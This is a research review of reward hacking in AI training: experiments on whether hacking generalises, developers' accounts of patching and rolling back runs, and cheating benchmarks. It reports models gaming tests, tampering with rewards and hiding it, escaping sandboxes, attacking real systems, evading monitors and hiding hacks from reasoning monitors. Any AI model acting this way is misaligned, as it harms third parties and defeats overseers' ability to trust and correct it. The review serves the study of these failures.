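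The model had never trained on that last situation, but it edited its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or 0.14%. In seven of those trials it also hid the edit. A model trained only to be helpful never tried to tamper in 100,000 trials.

Tampering with the reward is very different from flattery, so the model had learned more than a single memorised exploit. Tampering is more similar to altering a checklist, since both involve editing a record of the model's own success. The researchers had also told the model that it was in training and let it plan on a scratchpad that it believed nobody would read. The experiment shows that hacking can carry over in this way, but gives little evidence about how often it does in ordinary training runs.

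Even so, at a rate of 0.14%, a training step as large as Xiaomi's would contain around 34 tampering attempts, enough for training to reinforce tampering if it earned reward.

The researchers then trained away the sycophancy, as a developer might do after noticing only the most obvious gaming. Tampering fell substantially but remained more common than in the model that had never been through the curriculum. The earlier two-exploit example shows the same pattern when a late penalty removes less of the shared tendency than the original rewards added. Training directly against this related hack worked better than general training to be helpful, honest and harmless, which did not significantly change the rate of tampering.

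### A reward-seeker trained on production environments

In 2026, Anthropic ran a much larger experiment with a model the size of its Claude Opus models. It used reinforcement learning to train the model on 80 of its production environments that it knew were hackable. The aim was to approximate a real training run without the company's usual efforts to prevent and detect hacking.

The model learned to hack the environments, and its behaviour changed in other situations too. In simulated cybersecurity exercises, it broke out of its sandbox (the isolated system it was supposed to stay in), stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. In one exercise, it attacked an outside system even after describing it as real, although it had been told that no outside system was a permitted target. In another, it went ahead with an attack after finding notes from an earlier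 agent that had considered a similar one and stopped for ethical reasons.

In tests less related to code, the model was willing to tamper with its own reward function and repeatedly tried to evade safety monitoring so it could cheat on a task. It also gave advice on making biological weapons when this would satisfy a grader. Its written reasoning often expressed a strong desire for a high score. Of all these experiments, this one comes closest to showing a general disposition to hack, because tricks for passing software tests would not explain the advice about weapons.

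The model appeared well behaved when there was no clear grader or when misbehaving would not have earned a high reward. Anthropic found no evidence that it sabotaged research, tried to preserve itself or pursued reward beyond the current task. A developer who tested it only in ordinary conversations could easily have missed its tendency to misbehave for reward, so tests for general hacking should include situations in which the model can tell what will earn reward.

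The copy saved before this training never carried out an unauthorised attack in the simulations, so the training is a likely cause. However, a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of hacking from that of a large amount of additional reinforcement learning.

Anthropic's researchers suggested that hacking in training may have contributed to recent incidents in which models attacked real systems. Anthropic's assessment of four such incidents involving Claude models neither confirms nor rules this out. It identified recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model discounted signs that its targets were real. The biased reasoning appeared in some reinforcement-learning rollouts but did not become more common as training went on, and the investigators found no single cause for it.

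### A wide toolkit and a weak drive

Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, got a more limited result with two models with public weights, Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. It trained both on a varied set of hackable coding environments without telling them about the loopholes. Many environments required the model to adapt its exploit to the problem, so a single memorised command would not work everywhere.

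Both models learned to hack, but gpt-oss-120b did so more thoroughly. It overwrote tests, read out stored answers and replaced standard programs with fakes, often after writing "let's cheat" in its reasoning. In environments kept out of training, both models attempted hacks much more often than before training. One of these environments tested whether a model would take more processors than it was allowed, but the model hacked it in an unexpected way, by doing the long calculations in advance.

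But the carry-over was uneven. The models often tried the first exploit they thought of and then stopped. In a maze task, they could have found the file containing the reward function by searching the file system. They seldom searched, but they gamed the reward the few times they found the file. The researchers concluded that the models had learned many ways to hack but only a slight tendency to use them. Tests of character and of broader misbehaviour, such as sabotage, showed almost no change.

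Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, reused some of these environments to train the smaller gpt-oss-20b. They tested it on programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so that a model can pass only by hacking. On one set, the hacking rate rose from 3% to 38%. It rose only slightly on a second set, based on bugs in real software, and on a collection of short tasks that could be gamed in plain text. A strong disposition to hack should have raised the rates more evenly.

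The Redwood researchers also introduced a strongly worded ban on hacking midway through training but left the grader unchanged. Hacking and reward both dropped for a while, then rose again. This kind of patch changes the policy's instructions but not the reward for hacking, and training soon overcame the ban.

### Testing what a model believes about its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a second team (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) measured whether the same two models had become reward-seekers. They point out that a model can hack out of habit, for example by always skipping difficult tests, without considering what its grader rewards. They therefore changed models' beliefs about the grader and measured how much their behaviour changed to match.

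They trained two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. In one copy's documents, graders prefer a particular coding style while another authority, such as the user, prefers the opposite. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. The result is

grader gap = rate of the style when the grader prefers it − rate when the grader prefers the opposite

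The gap is zero if the grader's preferences influence the model no more than the other authority's, and 100 percentage points if the model always follows the grader. Including an opposing authority helps rule out the simpler explanation that the model treats whatever graders reward as what users want.

According to *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the full paper on this work, Redwood's training raised gpt-oss-120b's average gap from 33 to 86 points on a choice between two ways of writing loops. Kimi K2.5's gap rose from 2 to 15 points.

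For gpt-oss-120b, a gap of 86 points looks more like a general disposition than a set of learned tricks. Both findings can be right because the tests differ. In the belief test, the grader's preference is already clear and the model can comply without extra effort, whereas in the maze it first had to investigate. The model may follow the grader's preferences when they are obvious but make little effort to discover them otherwise. A small penalty on long rollouts during Redwood's training may also have discouraged that effort.

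This distinction matters once a patch blocks a familiar exploit. To keep hacking, the policy must then search for another exploit, and sensitivity to a known preference does not guarantee that it will.

### Held-out exploits

In *Investigating reward hacking*, the research group EleutherAI tested more directly whether hacking carries over to new exploits. The researchers built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, each with its own flawed grader. They trained models on examples of 13 types and tested them on the other 13. They used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples, because reinforcement learning had produced very little hacking in their Qwen 3 models unless the researchers asked for it.

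| Model after fine-tuning | Held-out exploits found when asked to hack | When not asked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | About 35% | About 25% |
| Qwen 3 32B | About 35% | Under 5% |

The two models were about equally able to find new exploits, but only GPT-OSS 20B often did so unprompted. A developer who measured only unprompted hacking would conclude that Qwen had learned little, even though its ability to find held-out exploits had improved significantly. If later training rewarded hacking, that ability could help Qwen find exploits more easily.

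Fine-tuning mostly made the models more reliable at exploits they could already find when asked. Some models managed a few exploits, such as replacing a function that the grader relied on, only after fine-tuning. What the models gained was closer to a set of techniques than to a tendency to hack. Because they imitated successful hacks instead of discovering them, the experiment does not show that reinforcement learning would have the same effect.

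### Hacking that resurfaces

*Countdown-Code* also tested, using arithmetic puzzles, whether hacking in earlier training data could return later. The researchers first trained eight models with reinforcement learning alone, and only two learned to hack. They then fine-tuned the others on about 15,600 solutions written by a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept every solution that passed the tests, including fewer than 200 hacks (about 1.2%).

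The fine-tuned models almost never hacked at first, but in several of them hacking spread within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up hacking in 96% of attempts. Hacking did not spread in some other models, including Llama3.1-8B, which had been trained on the same examples. When the researchers removed the hacks before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, hacking stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78% of puzzles, more than under any other countermeasure.

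The examples presumably made the hack common enough for reward to amplify it, and pretraining can do the same. Hacking in a patched run can therefore come from data the developer prepared before the run began.

Both models hacked in a very narrow way. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct nearly always rewrote the checking function to report success, and a smaller model that had learned to hack without the examples always changed the puzzle's target number. By this measure, each had learned little more than a memorised exploit.

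On a standard set of programming problems, however, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct used a different trick: it wrote code that returned the answers to the visible tests. A monitoring model classified 38% of its passing solutions as hacks, up from 3% before any of this training. The researchers conclude that it had learned a general disposition to exploit graders rather than a particular technique. But a collection of specific tricks seems enough to explain the result, since returning stored answers is a well-known one. The rate is also a share of passing solutions, so it would rise even without more hacking if the model became worse at solving problems honestly.

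### Does discouragement spread too?

Penalties for one hack can reduce others, as the earlier results on sycophancy and code gaming showed. In *Countdown-Code*, the largest penalty for hacking the puzzles lowered hacking on the programming problems from 38% to 15% of passing solutions. On a harder set of problems, hacking fell from 14% to 3%. These penalties applied from the start of reinforcement learning, so they mostly prevented the tendency to hack from growing.

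*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) found a similar benefit in tasks where breaking a stated rule earned more reward than any permitted strategy. In one task, an agent could complete more jobs by calling an outside service more often than it was authorised to. Some policies were trained on task reward alone, while others also lost 1 point of reward for any violation. Shen then took policies trained on limits of this kind and tested them in 32 unfamiliar workflows, where the rules about evidence changed as the agent worked. The penalised policy completed 89.1% without a violation, compared with 53.1% for the policy trained on task reward alone. Both policies did all the work, so the penalised policy did not avoid violations by doing less.

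Khursheed and colleagues found that such carry-over can fail to reach coding tasks. Before exposing gpt-oss-20b to hackable environments, they taught some copies a set of rules that included never gaming an evaluation. These copies still learned to hack coding tasks, but on the short text tasks they hacked about half as often as the model that wasn't taught the rules. Rewarding the model for following the rules in conversation throughout the hackable training didn't reduce hacking in code either.

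Discouraging hacking on one task therefore seems to reduce it most on other tasks that the model treats as similar. A penalty on one kind of test tampering may reduce hacking in other coding environments but do little to stop the model from exploiting an essay grader.

### Models, variety or amount of training?

The results range from one repeated trick to attacks on other organisations' systems:

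| Model and training | What carried over | Closest grade |
|---|---|---|
| Opus-sized model, 80 production environments | Attacks, reward tampering and evasion of monitoring, where these could earn reward | Disposition, limited to the task |
| gpt-oss-120b, varied coding environments | Many tricks, little searching, strong response to graders' wishes | Toolkit, with signs of a disposition |
| Kimi K2.5, the same environments | Some tricks, weak response to graders' wishes | Toolkit |
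| GPT-OSS 20B, examples of 13 exploit types | About a quarter of held-out exploits, unprompted | Toolkit |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, arithmetic puzzles | Copying visible test answers on ordinary programming problems | Between a memorised exploit and a toolkit |

Differences between models clearly explain part of this. EleutherAI gave GPT-OSS and Qwen the same examples and got very different rates of unprompted hacking. Redwood trained Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b on the same environments but had more trouble finding settings that worked for Kimi. Before training, gpt-oss-120b's grader gap was already 33 points, while Kimi's was 2.

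The evidence on whether varied loopholes make hacking more general is less clear. Variety could favour a general disposition to hack, because no single trick works everywhere, or it could teach many separate tricks. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained models at the UK AI Security Institute on programming problems with three fixed exploits, which were less varied than Redwood's environments. Some of their models still misbehaved more outside the training tasks than Redwood's did, for example by trying to disrupt monitoring. The effect was inconsistent, and it was small or absent in gpt-oss-120b, the one model that both teams trained. This suggests that the difference came more from the choice of model than from variety, but neither team varied the number of exploits while keeping everything else the same.

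Counting environments can also overstate how varied they are. In one of Redwood's environments, gpt-oss-120b learned to replace the program that runs commands with one that always reports success, and this exploit worked on every task. The environment had many tests that a model could not overwrite or answer from memory, and the researchers had expected it to require fresh reasoning each time. Selection for general hacking depends on how many different exploits a policy needs to keep earning reward.

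The best evidence on how the amount of training matters comes from Højmark and colleagues, who applied their belief test to successive checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a single run without safety training. The grader gap grew during the run, while the influence of other authorities changed much less. In a later checkpoint, even keeping a promise to a supervisor depended heavily on whether the model believed that graders rewarded honesty. Because the checkpoints came from the same run, differences between models cannot explain the trend. Anthropic's large run fits this pattern. The Redwood researchers also suspected that their training was too short or too weak to produce a stronger drive.

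The share of hackable tasks does not predict the outcome on its own. In one of Shen's experiments, only 25% of the training tasks rewarded violations, but after 128 updates a 4-billion-parameter model broke the rules for extra reward in 97.9% of attempts on one task. Hacking stayed rare when Lu and colleagues left the same share of their tasks exploitable. A model can easily stumble on making a few more calls to a service than permitted, but it may need many attempts to discover a software exploit. How often the model hacks before training probably matters more than the share of tasks that reward hacking.

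### Closing loopholes partway through

Most of these experiments varied which loopholes were open but never closed any during training. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) closed some during training in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*. They trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on problems whose tests it could cheat in three ways: returning an object that compares as equal to everything, exiting early, or altering a file that configures the test software. At about step 180, when 40% of rollouts were hacks, they copied the model and continued training each copy with a different grader.

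In three copies, two of the exploits were blocked and one was left open. Sixty steps later, the open exploit appeared in 49–61% of rollouts, depending on which one it was. Without any blocks, total hacking levelled off at about 65%. Closing two of three loopholes on the same tasks therefore did little to reduce hacking, much as in the arithmetic puzzles with an imperfect detector.

Another copy of the model trained with a complete set of tests, and its hacking rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and then to 3%. The researchers also showed this copy a fixed set of hacks and asked whether each one solved the task, whether the flawed grader would accept it, and why. The share of hacks for which it answered all three questions correctly stayed at about 73%, so accurate grading sharply reduced the hacking but didn't remove the knowledge behind it. In a copy that received random rewards, that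 share fell towards the 15% typical of an honest model.

When Beigi and colleagues restored the flawed grader after 80 steps, hacking returned to 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time. The 3% of hacks that remained could explain the faster return, though a lasting skill could too. Under plain policy gradient with a constant reward lead, a behaviour that starts at 0.4% takes about 7.5 times as long to reach 25% as one that starts at 3%, which matches the observed ratio. Under either explanation, reopening a loophole late in a run is riskier than one would expect from the low hacking rate.

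The model had encountered all three loopholes before any were blocked, so it could switch to the one left open using only specific hacks it already knew. Testing for more general hacking would require closing a series of loopholes during training, then testing the model on a held-out loophole and comparing it with a copy trained without the closures.

Hacking can also become general when nobody closes loopholes. Anthropic's model developed its disposition in environments deliberately left hackable, so a similar disposition after a patched run would not show that the patches had caused it. Patches might even have limited it by reducing the amount of hacking that training rewarded. But a patched run could also teach models to keep searching for loopholes, which Redwood's environments seldom did. Models there could usually earn reward with a familiar trick and had little reason to keep searching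 when their first attempt failed. If each patch disables the familiar trick but leaves another loophole within reach, training rewards the policies that keep searching.

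## Developers' reports from large training runs

Production runs contain far more varied loopholes than the experiments described so far, and developers repair them while the model trains. Anthropic and *Maco-RL* describe such repairs, and Google describes a penalty that went wrong. None of these reports includes a matching model trained without the repairs, so they are better evidence of how hacking and patching proceed at scale than of what patches select for.

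### Three days of discarded training

In February 2026, Anthropic's developers noticed two odd habits in Claude Mythos Preview partway through its reinforcement learning. The model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It also kept adding excessive disclaimers and caveats to game a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic traces the notes to environments whose prompts mentioned a reviewer. The developers went back to a copy of the model saved before it learned these habits, losing three days of training, and changed the environments to stop it from learning them again.

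The notes show what rollback adds to a patch. If the developers had only repaired the environments with a reviewer, notes would have lost reward there. But most other tasks use a grader that runs tests, and comments don't affect the test results, so adding a note doesn't change the reward. Training on those tasks would not discourage the habit, which would fade there only if the effect of the penalty carried over from the repaired tasks. Returning to the saved copy removes the habit from every task at once.

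This works only if developers notice the problem early. Anthropic did not detect the tendency to reward hack in an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, until late in training. By then, going back to a clean copy could have meant discarding much of the run. Anthropic gives no rates for the two habits before or after the rollback, so it is hard to judge how well the repair worked.

### More environments than anyone could vet

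After Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic expanded its monitoring from a few classifiers to an automated review of every environment before and during training. By spring 2026, the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them, and a person had to rule on each one that the system flagged.

The worked model in the section on changing rewards starts with a fixed set of loopholes that patches gradually reduce. If new environments keep arriving, the number of flawed ones in training is roughly the number that arrive each week times the number of weeks each takes to fix. Suppose a company adds 100 environments a week, 10% of them are flawed, and each flaw takes two weeks to fix. About 20 flawed environments are in use at any time. If the company doubles production and the backlog stretches the repair time to six weeks, the number rises to 120. The policy then has six times as many flaws to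 exploit, even though developers eventually fix twice as many each week.

In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. Its engineers overhauled the underlying software and required rewards and environments to follow an agreed specification. They also asked environment owners to test and fix their environments, and every repaired environment had to pass a new review before returning to training. During the freeze, Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix.

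That figure includes broken tasks and misconfigurations, so fewer than 10% may have been open to hacking. Broken tasks can still encourage hacking, because honest attempts at them receive no reward. Anthropic found that environments where models can cheat, or can't succeed without cheating, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour.

A later model, Claude Mythos 5, encountered such tasks in training, where flaws in some computer-use environments had made the intended solution unavailable. The model sometimes fabricated data, guessed passwords or bypassed logins, and justified this by saying that the website or application was simulated. In its assessment of the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic estimates that this behaviour occurred in 0.65% of rollouts on these kinds of task early in training and 0.14% late in training. The company has since fixed or removed many of the environments.

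Some flawed environments also stayed in training longer because human reviewers dismissed correct flags from the automated monitors as false alarms. More monitoring would not have prevented this. If monitors catch 90% of flawed environments and reviewers wrongly dismiss a fifth of those flags, only 72% get repaired. Reviewers are probably more likely to dismiss exploits that resemble legitimate work, so patching would remove the obvious exploits and leave the convincing ones earning reward. Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing flags.

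### Copied answers and broken tool calls

*Maco-RL* trained models with 27 billion parameters on a mixture of office work, command-line tasks, bug fixes and new software features. As noted earlier, 12% of all rollouts on the feature-building tasks contained copied code, as did 43% of those that earned reward. This implies that a rollout that copied was about 5.3 times as likely to earn reward as one that did not.

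The models found copies of the solutions in several places. On one bug-fixing task, a model retrieved the official fix from the project's version history. On a feature-building task, a model copied the code from a leftover build directory. In another case, a model recovered the code from a parallel source directory and then fixed the resulting import errors. Other copies were in packaged archives and software caches. Deleting only the version history would have left the other sources available.

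The developers removed the revealing history, build leftovers, installed copies of the target projects and parallel directories. They also isolated the test files and restored them before grading, so tampering could not affect the score. This is closer to removing what a whole class of exploits depends on than to blocking one command, but it covers only the leaks the developers found.

The developers do not report how often the policy copied code after these repairs. Attempts to copy may have persisted even if copying no longer earned reward. Before training on the feature-building tasks, they had a model attempt each one eight times, and it failed all eight attempts on 83% of them. When every rollout in a group fails, training does not discourage attempts at a patched exploit, so on many of these tasks it may not have discouraged the policy from looking for copies.

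*Maco-RL* also describes a series of repairs after which training stayed stable, but these addressed a different failure. On the office tasks, the judging model was too lenient towards malformed tool calls. At step 93, one rollout received full reward even though the software had rejected 90 calls over 144 turns. By step 95, every office rollout used for training contained rejected calls, and the reward soon collapsed. The developers went back to an earlier copy three times:

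| Restarted from | New safeguard | When the problem returned |
|---|---|---|
| Step 70 | Subtract 0.1 from the reward for each format error | Step 146 |
| Step 130 | Halve the response length and allow 50 turns instead of 150 | Step 187 |
| Step 170 | Stop the rollout with zero reward at the first malformed call | Had not returned by step 270 |

The policy was losing its ability to use tools, and the defect spread because the judge was lenient. The stable period is therefore not evidence about whether removing the leaked code ended the copying. The restarts do show that a problem can return when developers combine rollback with an incomplete repair. The first two began from copies that still worked, and the problem returned after 76 and 57 steps. The third has lasted longer, but it also kept the earlier safeguards, so the stricter rule may not be the only reason.

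### A penalty on what the model wrote

Google's case involved no patch, but it shows how quickly training can favour hacks that a grader cannot see. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

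| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with hacking | Rose by 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone reading only the reasoning would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half. If the features in the second row track the number of hacks, silent hacks became about four times as common, while hacks the model discussed fell by only about 10%. The much larger drop in hacking-related terms suggests that the model also wrote less about the hacks it still mentioned.

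The penalty favoured undetected hacks, as the imperfect detectors did in the earlier experiments. This did not require the model to plan to hide what it was doing. The ratio of silent to open hacks grew by a factor of 4.5, which corresponds to an accumulated reward lead of about 1.5 for silent hacks under the replicator equation.

Google also had a comparable run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning. Hacking-related wording stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in such wording. But the comparison does not show that the penalty caused the 26% rise in signs of hacking, which might have happened anyway. The results also come from a single small run.

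Developers often find exploits by reading what the model writes, so a change like this makes later patching harder. A reviewer relying only on the reasoning could have caught at most 89% of hacks at the start of Google's run and 64% at the end. Google cites the case as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning. Anthropic found that it had accidentally trained on the model's reasoning in a fraction of its runs because of several misconfigurations. When it later added a classifier to detect attempts to escape from training environments, it adapted the classifier to avoid giving models an incentive to evade it.

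A model's written reasoning can also mislead a monitor even when the model hides nothing. In one of the incidents Anthropic investigated, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository while repeatedly writing that its environment was simulated. An offline monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read this reasoning and about 50% when it could not.

### Newer and older Claude models

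After the incidents, Anthropic tested eight of its production models in simulated versions of similar situations. In one, the model had to retrieve a secret from a target computer, but the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. In another, it could not finish a coding task without probing or breaking out of its sandbox. The table lists the models in Anthropic's order, with the most recent at the bottom:

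| Model | Took a severely harmful action to get the secret | Tried to escape the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Escape attempts generally became less common in newer models, with Mythos 5 as the main exception. Harmful actions showed no such trend. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5 but somewhat worse than Opus 4.6 and 4.7, so newer models improved on this test only relative to Mythos 5.

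Anthropic has not confirmed why the models differ. It suspects that reward hacking in training is the main cause, and it believes that removing exploitable environments has helped its recent models. Its best evidence is the model it deliberately trained to hack, which carried out a simulated attack in 38% of runs, while none of the production models did. This makes the explanation plausible, but that model had far more exposure to hacking than a production model should, so the result does not show how much of the difference between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 came from better environments.

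Anthropic also measured the biased reasoning it had identified in the incidents. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, Mythos 5 averaged about 4 and the two newest models about 1.7. The company had not been tracking this behaviour closely when it trained the newest models, so training aimed at the test is unlikely to explain their improvement. The trend was again uneven, since Mythos Preview had scored 2.4, better than Mythos 5.

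The most useful figures on selection come from the training runs themselves. Anthropic used a classifier to find rollouts in which the model recognised a constraint, reasoned its way around it, then violated it. In 42% of the rollouts flagged during Mythos 5's training, the model reasoned in some form that the tests would not check for a violation. Another 13% involved finding a loophole in the rules. This reasoning is close to the general hacking strategy of looking for whatever the grader fails to check.

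If repairs during training had strongly favoured that strategy, the share of flagged rollouts should have grown over each run. Across the five runs that Anthropic examined, it instead fell from 4.1% to 2.1% for Mythos Preview and from 3.4% to 2.0% for Mythos 5, and stayed between about 2.4% and 2.9% for the other three models. This is some evidence against strong selection for general hacking in production. The evidence is limited because the rates combine several forms of biased reasoning, so one form could have grown while others shrank. The classifier also relied on the model putting its reasoning into words, and Google's accident shows how that can change.

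### What else changed between models

Besides addressing flaws in its environments, Anthropic added alignment environments, which teach a model where to stop. For example, developers add a legitimate obstacle that makes an ordinary task impossible, then reward the model only if it accepts failure without trying to get round the obstacle. In terms of the worked model, this raises the reward for honest behaviour on tasks where honest work would otherwise earn nothing, so it can reduce hacking without closing any loopholes.

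Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with early alignment environments and one without them. The version without them was also trained with a new penalty for asking unnecessary questions. Employees found that version much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now considers removing the alignment environments a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misbehaviour.

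A later experiment supports this. Anthropic took a copy of the model saved midway through reinforcement learning, which had an average biased-reasoning score of 5.2, and trained it with a wider range of alignment environments. Its score fell to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. That 1.3-point difference is about half the gap between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. If the effect was similar in Mythos 5.1, alignment training alone could explain much of the improvement that might otherwise be credited to repaired environments.

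The models also differ in their capabilities and in the mixture of tasks they trained on. A more capable model can solve more tasks honestly, which makes hacking less rewarding even if every loophole stays open. In the tests, another AI system simulated the surroundings and tried to elicit bad behaviour. In every run where a model did something severely harmful to get the secret, it had expressed the belief that at least part of the situation was fake. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 reached that conclusion less often than Mythos 5, so part of their improvement may come from how they interpreted the test.

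Finally, developers decide what to publish. Anthropic described its rollback and freeze after its models had attacked real systems, so it had an obvious reason to show that it had been working on the problem. However, its account and Google's both include several embarrassing mistakes. Developers also can report only the hacking they notice. If patches made hacks harder to recognise, developers might sincerely report that the patches had worked. Anthropic has given METR, an independent evaluator, wide-ranging access to transcripts and staff to investigate the incidents, which should make its account of them easier to check.

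### Why patching cannot take all the credit for lower cheating rates

Some developers' newest models rarely cheat in independent tests. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the test has 25 scenarios across 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, and Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for Grok 4.7.

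Gray Swan keeps its test items private, so developers could not have patched these scenarios during training. The low rates are therefore hard to reconcile with the idea that repeated patching inevitably produces a model that cheats wherever it can. But patching may not have caused the low rates. Gray Swan tested finished models, whose developers may also have added alignment training, made the models better at solving tasks without cheating, or started from better base models. Without a version of GPT-6.2 Astra trained on unpatched environments, we cannot tell whether patching lowered its cheating rate or raised a tendency to cheat that other training then suppressed.

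The test also counts behavior outside the usual definition of reward hacking. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared cache and deleted a large file that another team was still using. A model could avoid this by being more careful with other people's property, which has little to do with whether the graders used in its training had loopholes.

Results from different tests also shouldn't be read as a trend. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported on cybersecurity tests of five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) gives cheating rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. These are higher than the lowest rates in Gray Swan's test five months later, but the tasks were different.

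Mythos Preview's measured hacking rate depends heavily on the test. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's own evaluations, reports that the model hacked 37.5% of a set of impossible coding problems, compared with 45.0% for Opus 4.6. A prompt that discouraged hacking lowered the rates to 20.0% and 37.5%, respectively. The prompt reduced Mythos Preview's rate by 17.5 percentage points, more than the 7.5-point difference between the models without it, and required no training.

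The UK institute's researchers concluded that cheating depends heavily on training techniques, including alignment training, and not only on how capable a model is. Separating the effects of those techniques requires measurements during training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes trait selection decomposition, a framework for measuring how different training pressures make a trait more or less common. To make the comparison on held-out loopholes proposed earlier, developers could also split a production run partway through, as Anthropic did to test its alignment environments.
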